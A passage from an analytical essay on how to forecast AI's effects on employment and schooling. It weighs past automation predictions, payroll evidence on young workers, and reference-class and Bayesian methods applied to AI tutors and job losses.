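Simon forecast what machines could do, but he did not expect mass unemployment to follow. In a 1960 essay about the corporation of 1985, he argued that people would keep the work in which they had the greatest advantage over machines, and that more of them would have jobs involving face-to-face service. That prediction held up. American employment rose from about 71 million in 1965 to about 107 million in 1985, and much of the growth was in services.

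The most quoted figure about automation comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerization. Frey and Osborne judged 70 occupations by hand, with the help of other machine-learning researchers. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required. They classed an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of being automatable was above 70%.

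Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could technically do 47% of jobs after some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, regulation and public resistance, which would affect that number. Many readers missed the distinction between jobs that could be automated and jobs that will be. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss from AI Didn't Happen* (2022) treats the figure as a forecast that those jobs would probably be eliminated within 20 years.

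A fairer test is whether the jobs Frey and Osborne rated as risky did worse than the others. Between 2013 and 2018, their scores predicted changes in employment no better than older measures of how routine each job was. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that from 2019 to 2024 employment growth was weaker in high-risk and moderate-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, though wages rose in all three groups. The pandemic complicates this result, because it also hit jobs such as waiting tables, which Frey and Osborne had rated as highly automatable.

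Frey and Osborne were less accurate about which abilities machines would acquire first. They expected creative and social work to be among the hardest to automate. Broady and colleagues note that people now use AI heavily for writing, programming and customer service, and that many of these occupations looked relatively safe in 2013. Employment and pay still grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI is most applicable.

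In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and the United States still has a shortage of radiologists. Its training programs offered a record of about 1,200 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists that year than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

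AI did become good at parts of a radiologist's job. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women, AI let radiologists do 44% fewer readings without missing more cancers. But an observational study at three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, performing procedures and teaching. If AI halved the time spent on images, it would free about 18% of a radiologist's day, and seven years of 3% annual growth in demand would use that up. Hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would now have an even worse shortage of radiologists, since training one takes years.

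### Current forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of young workers' jobs, cites this forecast. Unlike most predictions about schools, it has numbers and a deadline, May 2030 at the latest. But Amodei said "could", so he can claim to have been right about the risk even if the jobs survive.

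The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its forecasters estimate the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their estimates range from 35% to 65% and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. All of them think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

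Their main evidence is an estimate by the research organization METR that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the boldest forecaster's model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the group now infers.

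This group keeps better records than most of the people who made predictions about schools. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised the figure to about 75%. The group was too optimistic about 2025 and then too cautious about 2026, whereas Edison and Negroponte erred in the same direction each time.

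| Prediction | Deadline | Could machines do the work? | What happened to the jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 1985 | No | American employment rose by about half |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs are at high risk | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Partly, but also much work they thought safer | No forecast of losses; total employment has grown |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists | 2021, or possibly 2026 | Some image reading | Demand for radiologists grew |
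| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs could go | 2030 | Not due | Not due |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026: 35–65% chance of AI able to do all office work | End of 2027 | Not due | No forecast |

Simon's forecast failed because the machines it depended on did not exist. Most forecasts about schools failed for a different reason. Schools could have shown Edison's films, for example, but chose not to. Simon's failure is therefore a reason to doubt predictions that machines will soon gain a new ability, but we can learn little from it about what employers will do once machines have that ability.

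### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence is from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew about 4%, so they found no sign of widespread job losses.

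Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

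A gap of 19% can arise partly because young people take other jobs instead of exposed ones, so it does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of the exposed jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would once have become programmers become electricians instead. The numbers are now 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, but everyone still has a job. Such shifts may explain much of the result, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only about 2%. That fall is still a poor outcome for the young, since employment grew in every older group.

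*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that it is not yet clear whether AI is causing the gap. AI is a plausible cause because the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education that jobs require, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT.

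National surveys have not shown a jump in graduate unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. These findings are compatible with the ADP results if young people who can't get jobs exposed to AI are taking other jobs. That would still be bad for a graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop.

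Evidence from other countries is mixed too. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for young workers generally. Such weakness could explain part of the decline in exposed jobs elsewhere.

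The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average. Their earnings and hours showed no significant effect up to 2024, and the study's estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. AI also created new tasks. Some teachers, for example, had to spend time checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. The study is strong evidence about early chatbots, but it is weak evidence about today's AI because the records end before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

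All this is far from what Amodei described, but his deadline is more than three years away. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026. Such an acceleration is possible if AI improves as quickly as Lifland and colleagues expect, but the payroll data do not show one so far.

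### Will reorganization still set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to other major technologies, such as electricity or the internet. They separate progress in AI models from the development of useful products and from the slower process in which people and organizations change how they work. A better model speeds up only the first of these. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, firms and regulators also need time to learn when they can rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people's jobs to shift toward specifying and supervising what AI does.

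The evidence so far mostly fits this view. Many American workers use generative AI, but only for a small part of their working hours. AI in radiology and in American factories went much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Their critics reply that these examples all concern tools that do part of a job. A factory had to move its machines to benefit from electric motors, but an AI system that could do everything an office worker does could join a company much as a new employee would, reading the same documents, attending the same meetings and answering the same emails. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called this a "drop-in remote worker". He expected companies to find it easier to use than earlier models, which they would have to fit into their work piece by piece. It could then spread quickly even among companies that had done little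 with weaker AI.

Lifland and colleagues can also argue that AI does not need to spread widely to have large effects. If AI replaces researchers at a few AI companies, those companies can improve it much faster, and they have the skills and the motive to reorganize at once. Slow adoption by hospitals or schools would not hold back these improvements, though it would delay when patients and pupils noticed a difference.

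Telephone switching shows that a machine can do a whole job and still take decades to spread. In the late 1880s and early 1890s, inventors built automatic switches that could connect a dialed call without an operator. But AT&T, which ran most American telephone lines, began installing them widely only around 1920 and finished in 1978. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the operator's work was tied to almost every other part of the business, including its equipment, prices and billing, and that the machines were at first profitable only in large cities.

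When a city switched to dialing, most of its telephone operators' jobs disappeared almost at once. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labor market afterwards were just as likely to find work, often as secretaries or in restaurants, but many former operators moved to lower-paid jobs or stopped working. A forecaster who looked only at the national adoption curve would have missed how abruptly operators lost their jobs.

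A drop-in AI worker could spread faster than automatic switches, because a company could hire it without replacing any equipment and dismiss it if it failed. AI could also do some of the reorganizing, for example by rewriting old software or finding approvals a bank no longer needs. It could not decide by itself who is legally responsible for a mistaken diagnosis, or make a customer trust it. AI that can do a whole office job does not yet exist, so four years of slow change with weaker models cannot settle how fast it would spread.

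Employment data could soon help distinguish the two views. If AI changes work only as fast as companies can reorganize, companies should keep adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners, and young firms should change the most. If AI systems arrive that can replace workers with little reorganization, experienced employees should begin to lose their jobs too, including those at old companies that had made little use of AI.

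The delays in the school record apply best to employers that resemble schools. Courts and public hospitals will probably keep their staff for years after AI can do much of the work, because they face little competition and the law requires a person to take responsibility. The delays are a weaker guide to software companies and call centers, where managers can measure the results within weeks and rivals can undercut anyone who waits.

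Technology has almost never replaced teachers, but that record does not carry over to other work in the same way. Teachers also supervise and motivate children, so software that only explains a subject leaves much of their job undone. But someone who calls a bank about a lost card usually wants only a new card. If AI can arrange that as well as a person, the history of classroom film, radio and computers gives no reason to expect that the bank will keep paying people to answer the phone.

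## How should forecasters adjust their base rates?

To assess a claim that AI will soon transform schools or jobs, a forecaster can turn it into a measurable question, work out how often similar claims came true, and adjust that rate for the evidence about AI. Choosing which past cases to count is harder than the arithmetic, because sensible people can choose different cases and get very different answers.

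### Turn the claim into a question

Suppose a company founder says that AI tutors will soon be part of every child's mathematics lessons. A testable version would be that, by the end of 2031, at least half of American public-school pupils in grades 6 to 8 will use an AI tutor in mathematics for an average of 30 minutes a week during term. Usage records from a national sample of schools would settle it. The forecaster should also decide in advance how to score the forecast if nobody collects those records. Researchers stopped counting online courses long before 2019, the year by which half of all courses were predicted to be online.

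The next step is to split the claim into the levels at which it could fail:

P(regular use) = P(access) × P(regular use, given access)

P(replacement) = P(regular use) × P(replacement, given regular use)

Learning gain needs a separate forecast, because it is an amount and not an event.

Film failed to replace books partly because few schools had projectors, so the failure rate for predictions of replacement already includes failures caused by poor access. A forecaster who applies another discount for poor access counts the same obstacle twice. The words "given access" and "given regular use" prevent this common mistake.

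### Base rates from a few cases

Eight of the best-known dated predictions about schools and colleges are Edison's from 1913 and 1925, Popular Science's for 1965, Papert's for 2008, Negroponte's for his laptops, Thrun's for 2022, Christensen's for 2019 and Drucker's for 2027. Seven have failed and Drucker's is about to. It would be rash to conclude that such predictions have no chance at all, so statisticians often estimate the rate from *k* successes in *n* cases as

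(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

Forecasters can estimate a base rate from a short record by adding half a success and half a failure to it. For 0 successes in 8 predictions, this gives 0.5/9, or about 6%. The estimate is very uncertain, because even if 31% of such predictions came true, all eight would fail about one time in twenty.

The count should also include four successes that people seldom quote. The Horizon panels were right about mobile devices in schools and, in 2019, about chatbots. Gates was right in 2023 that pupils would soon be able to get feedback on their writing from AI. Schools also came close to Clinton's goal of connecting every classroom to the internet by 2000. With 4 successes in 12 cases, the formula gives 4.5/13, or about 35%. Counting Clinton's goal as a miss, because only 77% of classrooms were connected in time, lowers the estimate to 27%.

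An older formula, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives 10% for the short list and 36% for the long one. Switching formulas changes the estimate by a few percentage points at most, while adding four cases changes it by almost 30.

All four successful predictions were about access or everyday use, while five of the eight failed ones were about replacing books, classes or campuses. The 6% base rate is therefore a better starting point for predictions that software will replace teachers than for predictions that pupils will use it.

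### No reference class is uniquely right

The 19th-century logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people who moved to Madeira became less healthy, but that nine in ten people with tuberculosis became healthier there. He then asked what to advise an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they don't determine whether to compare him with other English people or with other people who have tuberculosis. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

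Narrowing the class to English people with tuberculosis would help if enough of them had moved to Madeira. In a study of 52 real projects, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, 2021) found that forecasts became more accurate when the past projects shared more properties with the new one, but each added property left fewer projects to learn from, which made the results less reliable. No earlier AI tutors have five years of national data, so the narrowest class for AI tutors is empty.

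Forecasters can reasonably use several reference classes and take a weighted average of their base rates. The weights are a matter of judgment, so forecasters should also publish the forecast based on each class alone. Readers who think AI tutors resemble smartphones more than film projectors can then see how much that view changes the forecast.

### Does reference-class forecasting work?

The best tests of the outside view come from construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. Planners choose a class of similar finished projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project within it. If 80 of 100 comparable railways overran their budgets by 50% or less, then a new railway's budget has about an 80% chance of being enough once planners add 50% to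 it. Rail projects overran by 44.7% on average, and Flyvbjerg found no improvement in cost forecasts over 70 years.

He thinks planners make these errors partly because they are sincerely optimistic and partly because they understate costs on purpose to get their projects approved. Both causes probably affect promoters of teaching technology too. Someone judging their claims seldom needs to know which one is responsible, because past results reflect both.

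Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Britain also beat its target for finishing projects within budget, while American projects, whose planners did not use the method, fell short of the same standard. But a bigger budget reduces the overrun even if the project's cost stays the same. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million but only 5% over a budget of £131 million. The forecasts improved, but the smaller overruns do not show that the projects became cheaper.

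Other tests of reference class forecasting are mostly favorable. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that it beat the usual techniques for forecasting both cost and time. Sing, Kazeem and colleagues, in *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency*, compared it with risk analysis on 33 projects in Hong Kong. Its average error was 1% to 8%, depending on how cautious the planners wanted to be, compared with 17% for risk analysis. However, *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* followed a 23.6-billion-kroner Danish project that failed to meet its objectives despite using the method.

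In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found generally positive but mixed results. The method bases a forecast on the outcomes of past projects, and it helps only if those projects really are similar to the new one. In one of the studies, which covered 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some dams that lost money but also rejected some that were worth building, and the projects' overall economic performance would not have improved.

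Flyvbjerg himself warns that it is harder to find a good reference class for new technologies. Transport planners can draw on hundreds of finished roads, while a forecaster of AI in schools has about a dozen famous predictions about very different machines. The construction studies are good evidence for looking at past results first, but not for expecting forecasts about AI to be as accurate.

### Update on the evidence about AI

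To update a base rate, a forecaster converts the probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies by a *likelihood ratio*:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Evidence should change a forecast only if it is more likely under one outcome than the other. A packed product launch is weak evidence that pupils will use a product in five years, because failed products have packed launches too. Three trials that find low use of similar tutors are stronger evidence than one, but a forecaster who multiplies in a separate likelihood ratio for each will usually overreact, because their evidence can overlap.

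A trial's effect size needs a different adjustment. Let *m* be the middle of the range that earlier programs achieved, *s* the spread of that range, *x* the new trial's result and *e* its standard error. The adjusted estimate is

(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

This average gives more weight to whichever figure is more precise. Practice software usually produced gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD, so *m* is the midpoint, 0.125. Setting *s* at 0.06 assumes that about four programs in five fall within that range, which is a judgment. The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.258 SD, and its wide confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.118. That trial therefore gets about a fifth of the weight, and the estimate shrinks to 0.15 SD. The two-year trial in Tennessee found 0.06 to 0.08 SD, closer to the shrunken estimate than to the Sierra Leone result.

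AI models can help set the earlier range. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had language models predict the results of 39 economics papers from their published research plans. The models did substantially better than always predicting the average effect in the other papers, which gave a typical error of 0.082 SD. That error is as large as the entire gain in Tennessee, so a base rate for effects can be badly wrong about a single program.

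### Will half of middle-school pupils use an AI tutor?

Most pupils have a school laptop and many AI systems are free, so a 97% chance that almost all pupils will be able to use an AI tutor in 2031 is a cautious estimate.

The base rate for regular use is much harder to choose. "Regular use" here means that most middle-school pupils use an AI tutor in mathematics in most weeks, for any length of time. One possible reference class is the eight famous predictions. Another is the 22 technologies in the school Horizon Reports, about five of which were in regular use in ordinary classrooms by 2021. A third is technologies that teenagers could get without their school. The web, online video and smartphones reached most American teenagers, but online courses and virtual-reality headsets did not become a regular habit for most of them. That makes three successes in five, though choosing these five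 was a judgment.

Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% give a combined base rate of 23%. The third class gets the lowest weight because teenagers adopted those technologies mostly for entertainment and friendship, not for mathematics.

Pupils have seldom used AI tutors so far, which lowers the estimate. In Tennessee most pupils rarely wrote to Khanmigo, and in Arizona only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week. The chance of such low use in 2026 might be 30% if AI tutors were going to catch on by 2031, because new tools often start slowly, and 90% if they were not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30/90, or one-third.

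On the other side, AI tutors taught as well as human experts in *StudentBench*, and Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo so that it opens after a student makes a mistake. The chance of seeing such progress might be 75% if AI tutors were going to catch on and 50% if they were not, a ratio of 1.5. All four percentages are judgments.

The odds start at 0.23/0.77, or about 0.3. Multiplying by one-third and then by 1.5 halves them to 0.15, which is a probability of about 13%.

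The last step is to estimate whether pupils would reach 30 minutes a week, since even if most used a tutor every week, they might use it for only five or ten minutes. If regular use becomes common, a 40% chance that half of all pupils average 30 minutes seems reasonable, given how rarely pupils have reached that amount. The forecast is 0.97 × 0.13 × 0.40, or about 5%.

| Reference class | Successes | Base rate for regular use | Final forecast from this class alone |
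|---|---|---|---|
| Famous dated predictions | 0 of 8 | 6% | 1% |
| Technologies in the school Horizon Reports | 5 of 22 | 24% | 5% |
| Technologies teenagers got for themselves | 3 of 5 | 58% | 16% |
| All three, weighted | — | 23% | 5% |

The choice of class can change the forecast from 1% to 16%, but none of the three makes the claim likely.

The forecast also depends on how the question is worded. The 5% is for a question that counts only the minutes pupils spend working with the tutor itself. A looser question would count all the time they spend in practice software that includes a tutor, so a company could truthfully say it had met the target even if most pupils never asked its tutor a question. Suppliers are already adding AI tutors to such software, and schools can timetable its use. English pupils averaged 32 minutes a week on Maths-Whizz. The looser question gets a probability of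 about 25%, based on two judgments: an 85% chance that most mathematics software will include an AI tutor by 2031, and a 30% chance that half of pupils will then average 30 minutes on it.

The useful cases for estimating the chance of replacement are those where a technology came into regular use. There are five: television in Hagerstown, television in Samoa, radio in Wisconsin, classroom internet access and mobile devices. None of them took over most of the teaching, so the formula gives 0.5/6, or about 8%. Multiplying this by the 13% chance of regular use gives about a 1% chance that software will do most of the mathematics teaching for half of these pupils by 2031.

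New evidence could change these figures quickly. If the redesign led typical pupils to use Khanmigo every week, a likelihood ratio of 5 would be reasonable, raising the chance of regular use from 13% to 43%. NSSA's *Research in Progress to Better Understand High Impact Tutoring* (2026) describes a study of how classrooms that use an AI literacy tutor often differ from those that don't. If the study finds a practice that teachers elsewhere could copy, that would also be a reason to raise the forecast.

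### Will half of young people's jobs in exposed occupations go?

A comparable question about work is whether the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI will fall by at least half from its November 2022 level by the end of 2031. Forecasters could resolve it with the ADP payroll data, using the two most exposed of the five groups of occupations. By June 2026 this number had fallen by about 11%. To reach half by the deadline, it would have to fall by about 10% a year from then on, compared with about 3% a year so far.

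Past warnings are one reference class. The job losses people feared did not follow Simon's forecast for 1985, the automation scare of the 1960s or Hinton's forecast about radiologists. That is 0 of 3, which gives an estimated base rate of about 13%. Including Simon favors the skeptics, because he did not himself expect mass unemployment.

Occupations are another reference class. Machines eventually took over most of the work of telephone operators, elevator operators and typists, but not that of teachers or radiologists. Three large declines among five occupations give an estimate of 58%. This is probably too high, because people remember the occupations that disappeared. It also ignores how long the declines took. AT&T, for example, needed more than half a century to finish installing automatic switches. If an occupation that eventually declines has a 20% chance of doing so within a given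 nine years, the base rate is about 12%. The 20% is a judgment, but the two reference classes happen to agree, so 12% is a reasonable starting point.

The fall in young people's employment is weak evidence for the claim because a poor job market could also have caused it, so a likelihood ratio of 1.2 seems fair. The rapid improvement of AI is stronger evidence here than it was for tutoring, since employers can benefit from a more capable system even if no customer or pupil wants to talk to it. Such rapid progress might be 80% likely if the claim were true and 40% likely if it were false, a ratio of 2. Together, the two ratios raise the odds from 0.136 to 0.327, which gives a forecast of about 25%.

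Estimates of how soon AI might be able to do whole office jobs provide a check on the 25% forecast. Suppose the number of young workers in these occupations has a 50% chance of halving if AI progress is extremely rapid, and a 5% chance otherwise. The economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave exceptionally rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, which gives a forecast of 0.14 × 0.50 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 11%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI that can do all office work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, and the midpoint of 50% gives a forecast of about 28%. The 25% forecast is therefore closer to the view of people who expect rapid progress than to the economists' view.

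### What expert panels expect

The economists' 14% comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The median person in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year and a small fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, similar to what an aging population would cause anyway.

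These answers are compatible with a large fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, because many young people could take jobs in other occupations. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports a similarly calm short-term outlook. Its panel expected American unemployment of about 4.4% in mid-2027, and the most pessimistic quarter of panelists expected only about 4.7%.

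If AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the economists expect 55% of adults to be in the labor force by 2050, down from 62%, with about half of the fall due to AI. They are very unsure about this, and gave a 10% chance that the rate would be under 45%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, and only 5.2% comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

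A survey by Anthropic points the other way. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the company's employees think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current job by 2030, while only one in twenty American workers think so about theirs. But staff and workers who expected AI to do the same share of their own jobs had similar expectations about unemployment, so the two groups differ mainly over what AI will be able to do. Economists and Anthropic's staff may disagree because economists have studied how slowly earlier technologies affected the economy, while Anthropic's staff build and use the newest models.

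The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey series that began in 2025. According to Aigazine, the panel's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%. In another survey, the share was about 6% in mid-2026. An American middle-school pupil has roughly four hours of mathematics a week, and 18% of that is 43 minutes. If pupils took up AI tutors as fast as the panel expects workers to take up AI, the average pupil would pass the 30-minute mark. This is reason to suspect that 5% is too low, although workers have a much stronger reason to use a tool that saves them time than pupils have to answer a tutor's questions.

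Panel results also depend on how people read the question. Aigazine reported that experts put "23% odds" on rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panelists would later judge that progress had been rapid, not how likely rapid progress was. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its own report after readers complained.

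So far, forecasters have more often underestimated AI's abilities than exaggerated them. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours in early May, before the survey closed.

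Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Edison's and Negroponte's predictions needed a far larger adjustment, but the forecasts Todd scored were about what AI can do, not what schools or employers will do with it.

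Forecasters can also get an estimate from an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters. But a model trained on the same histories of film and radio that its user has read may well choose the same reference class, so its agreement adds less evidence than an independent opinion would.

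### Does Amara's law hold?

A popular rule for adjusting forecasts is Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future. According to this rule, people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If the rule were reliable, a forecaster could lower every five-year forecast and raise every thirty-year one.

Forecasts about schools support the part about the short run. The school Horizon panels were mostly too optimistic, and the famous promoters all set their deadlines too early. But the recent forecasts of AI's abilities were too pessimistic. Across technologies, Fye and colleagues found that predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

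The long-run part of the law has weaker support. Suppes's computer tutor fits well, since it was absent in 1976 and is available to almost everyone now. The internet may fit too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) puts the American share at about 92%. But film never replaced textbooks, even after a century, and teaching machines never became common. People usually illustrate the law with technologies that eventually succeeded, which would make almost any early skepticism look like an underestimate.

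The law also gives no dates for the short run or the long run, so no outcome can prove it wrong. It is a useful reminder that an overdue technology may still arrive, but forecasters can't use it to identify which ones will.

### When to discount less, or not at all

Being too skeptical hurts a forecaster's accuracy as much as being too enthusiastic. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between their stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true chance is *p*, a forecaster who says *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to their average penalty. When the true chance is 35%, a skeptic who says 6% and an enthusiast who says 64% are both off by 29 percentage points, so both add the same amount to their average penalty.

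Outside a forecasting contest, the harm from a wrong forecast depends on the decision it informs. A district that buys an AI tutor nobody uses has wasted money, but it can cancel the contract. A government that dismisses a 25% chance of heavy job losses among the young may have no retraining programs ready when they are needed. The hydroelectric study also shows the risk of too much skepticism, since a rule strict enough to reject every bad dam also rejects good ones.

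Some people object that long-range predictions about technology are unreliable however they are adjusted. Fisher and Severini describe strong skeptics who think nobody can make meaningful forecasts of this kind, and note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years. Expert surveys support the skeptics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date for AI that can match people at most tasks moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart, and the date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

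A forecaster who thinks the distant future is unpredictable should distrust any precise claim about 2050, including the claim that little will have changed, and should give moderate probabilities to both large and small effects. Unpredictability is less of a problem for 2031, because short-range forecasts have done better than long-range ones and most of the pupils, teachers and school buildings already exist. But five years is long enough for AI to improve beyond anything in the reference classes, so a forecaster should check the likelihood ratios every few months instead of defending the first forecast.

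Some claims need no discount for past failures. Surveys show that most American teenagers already use AI for schoolwork, so Edison's record is irrelevant to a forecast that most will do so in 2031. The same applies to most of what Gates told Fallon about cheap tutoring, since free chatbots can already explain almost any school subject. Forecasters also have little reason to discount a government target that measures only whether schools have certain equipment, if the equipment exists and the government has already paid for it. But the records of film, radio and MOOCs are relevant to claims that pupils will use an AI tutor every week, learn more from it, or no longer need a teacher.
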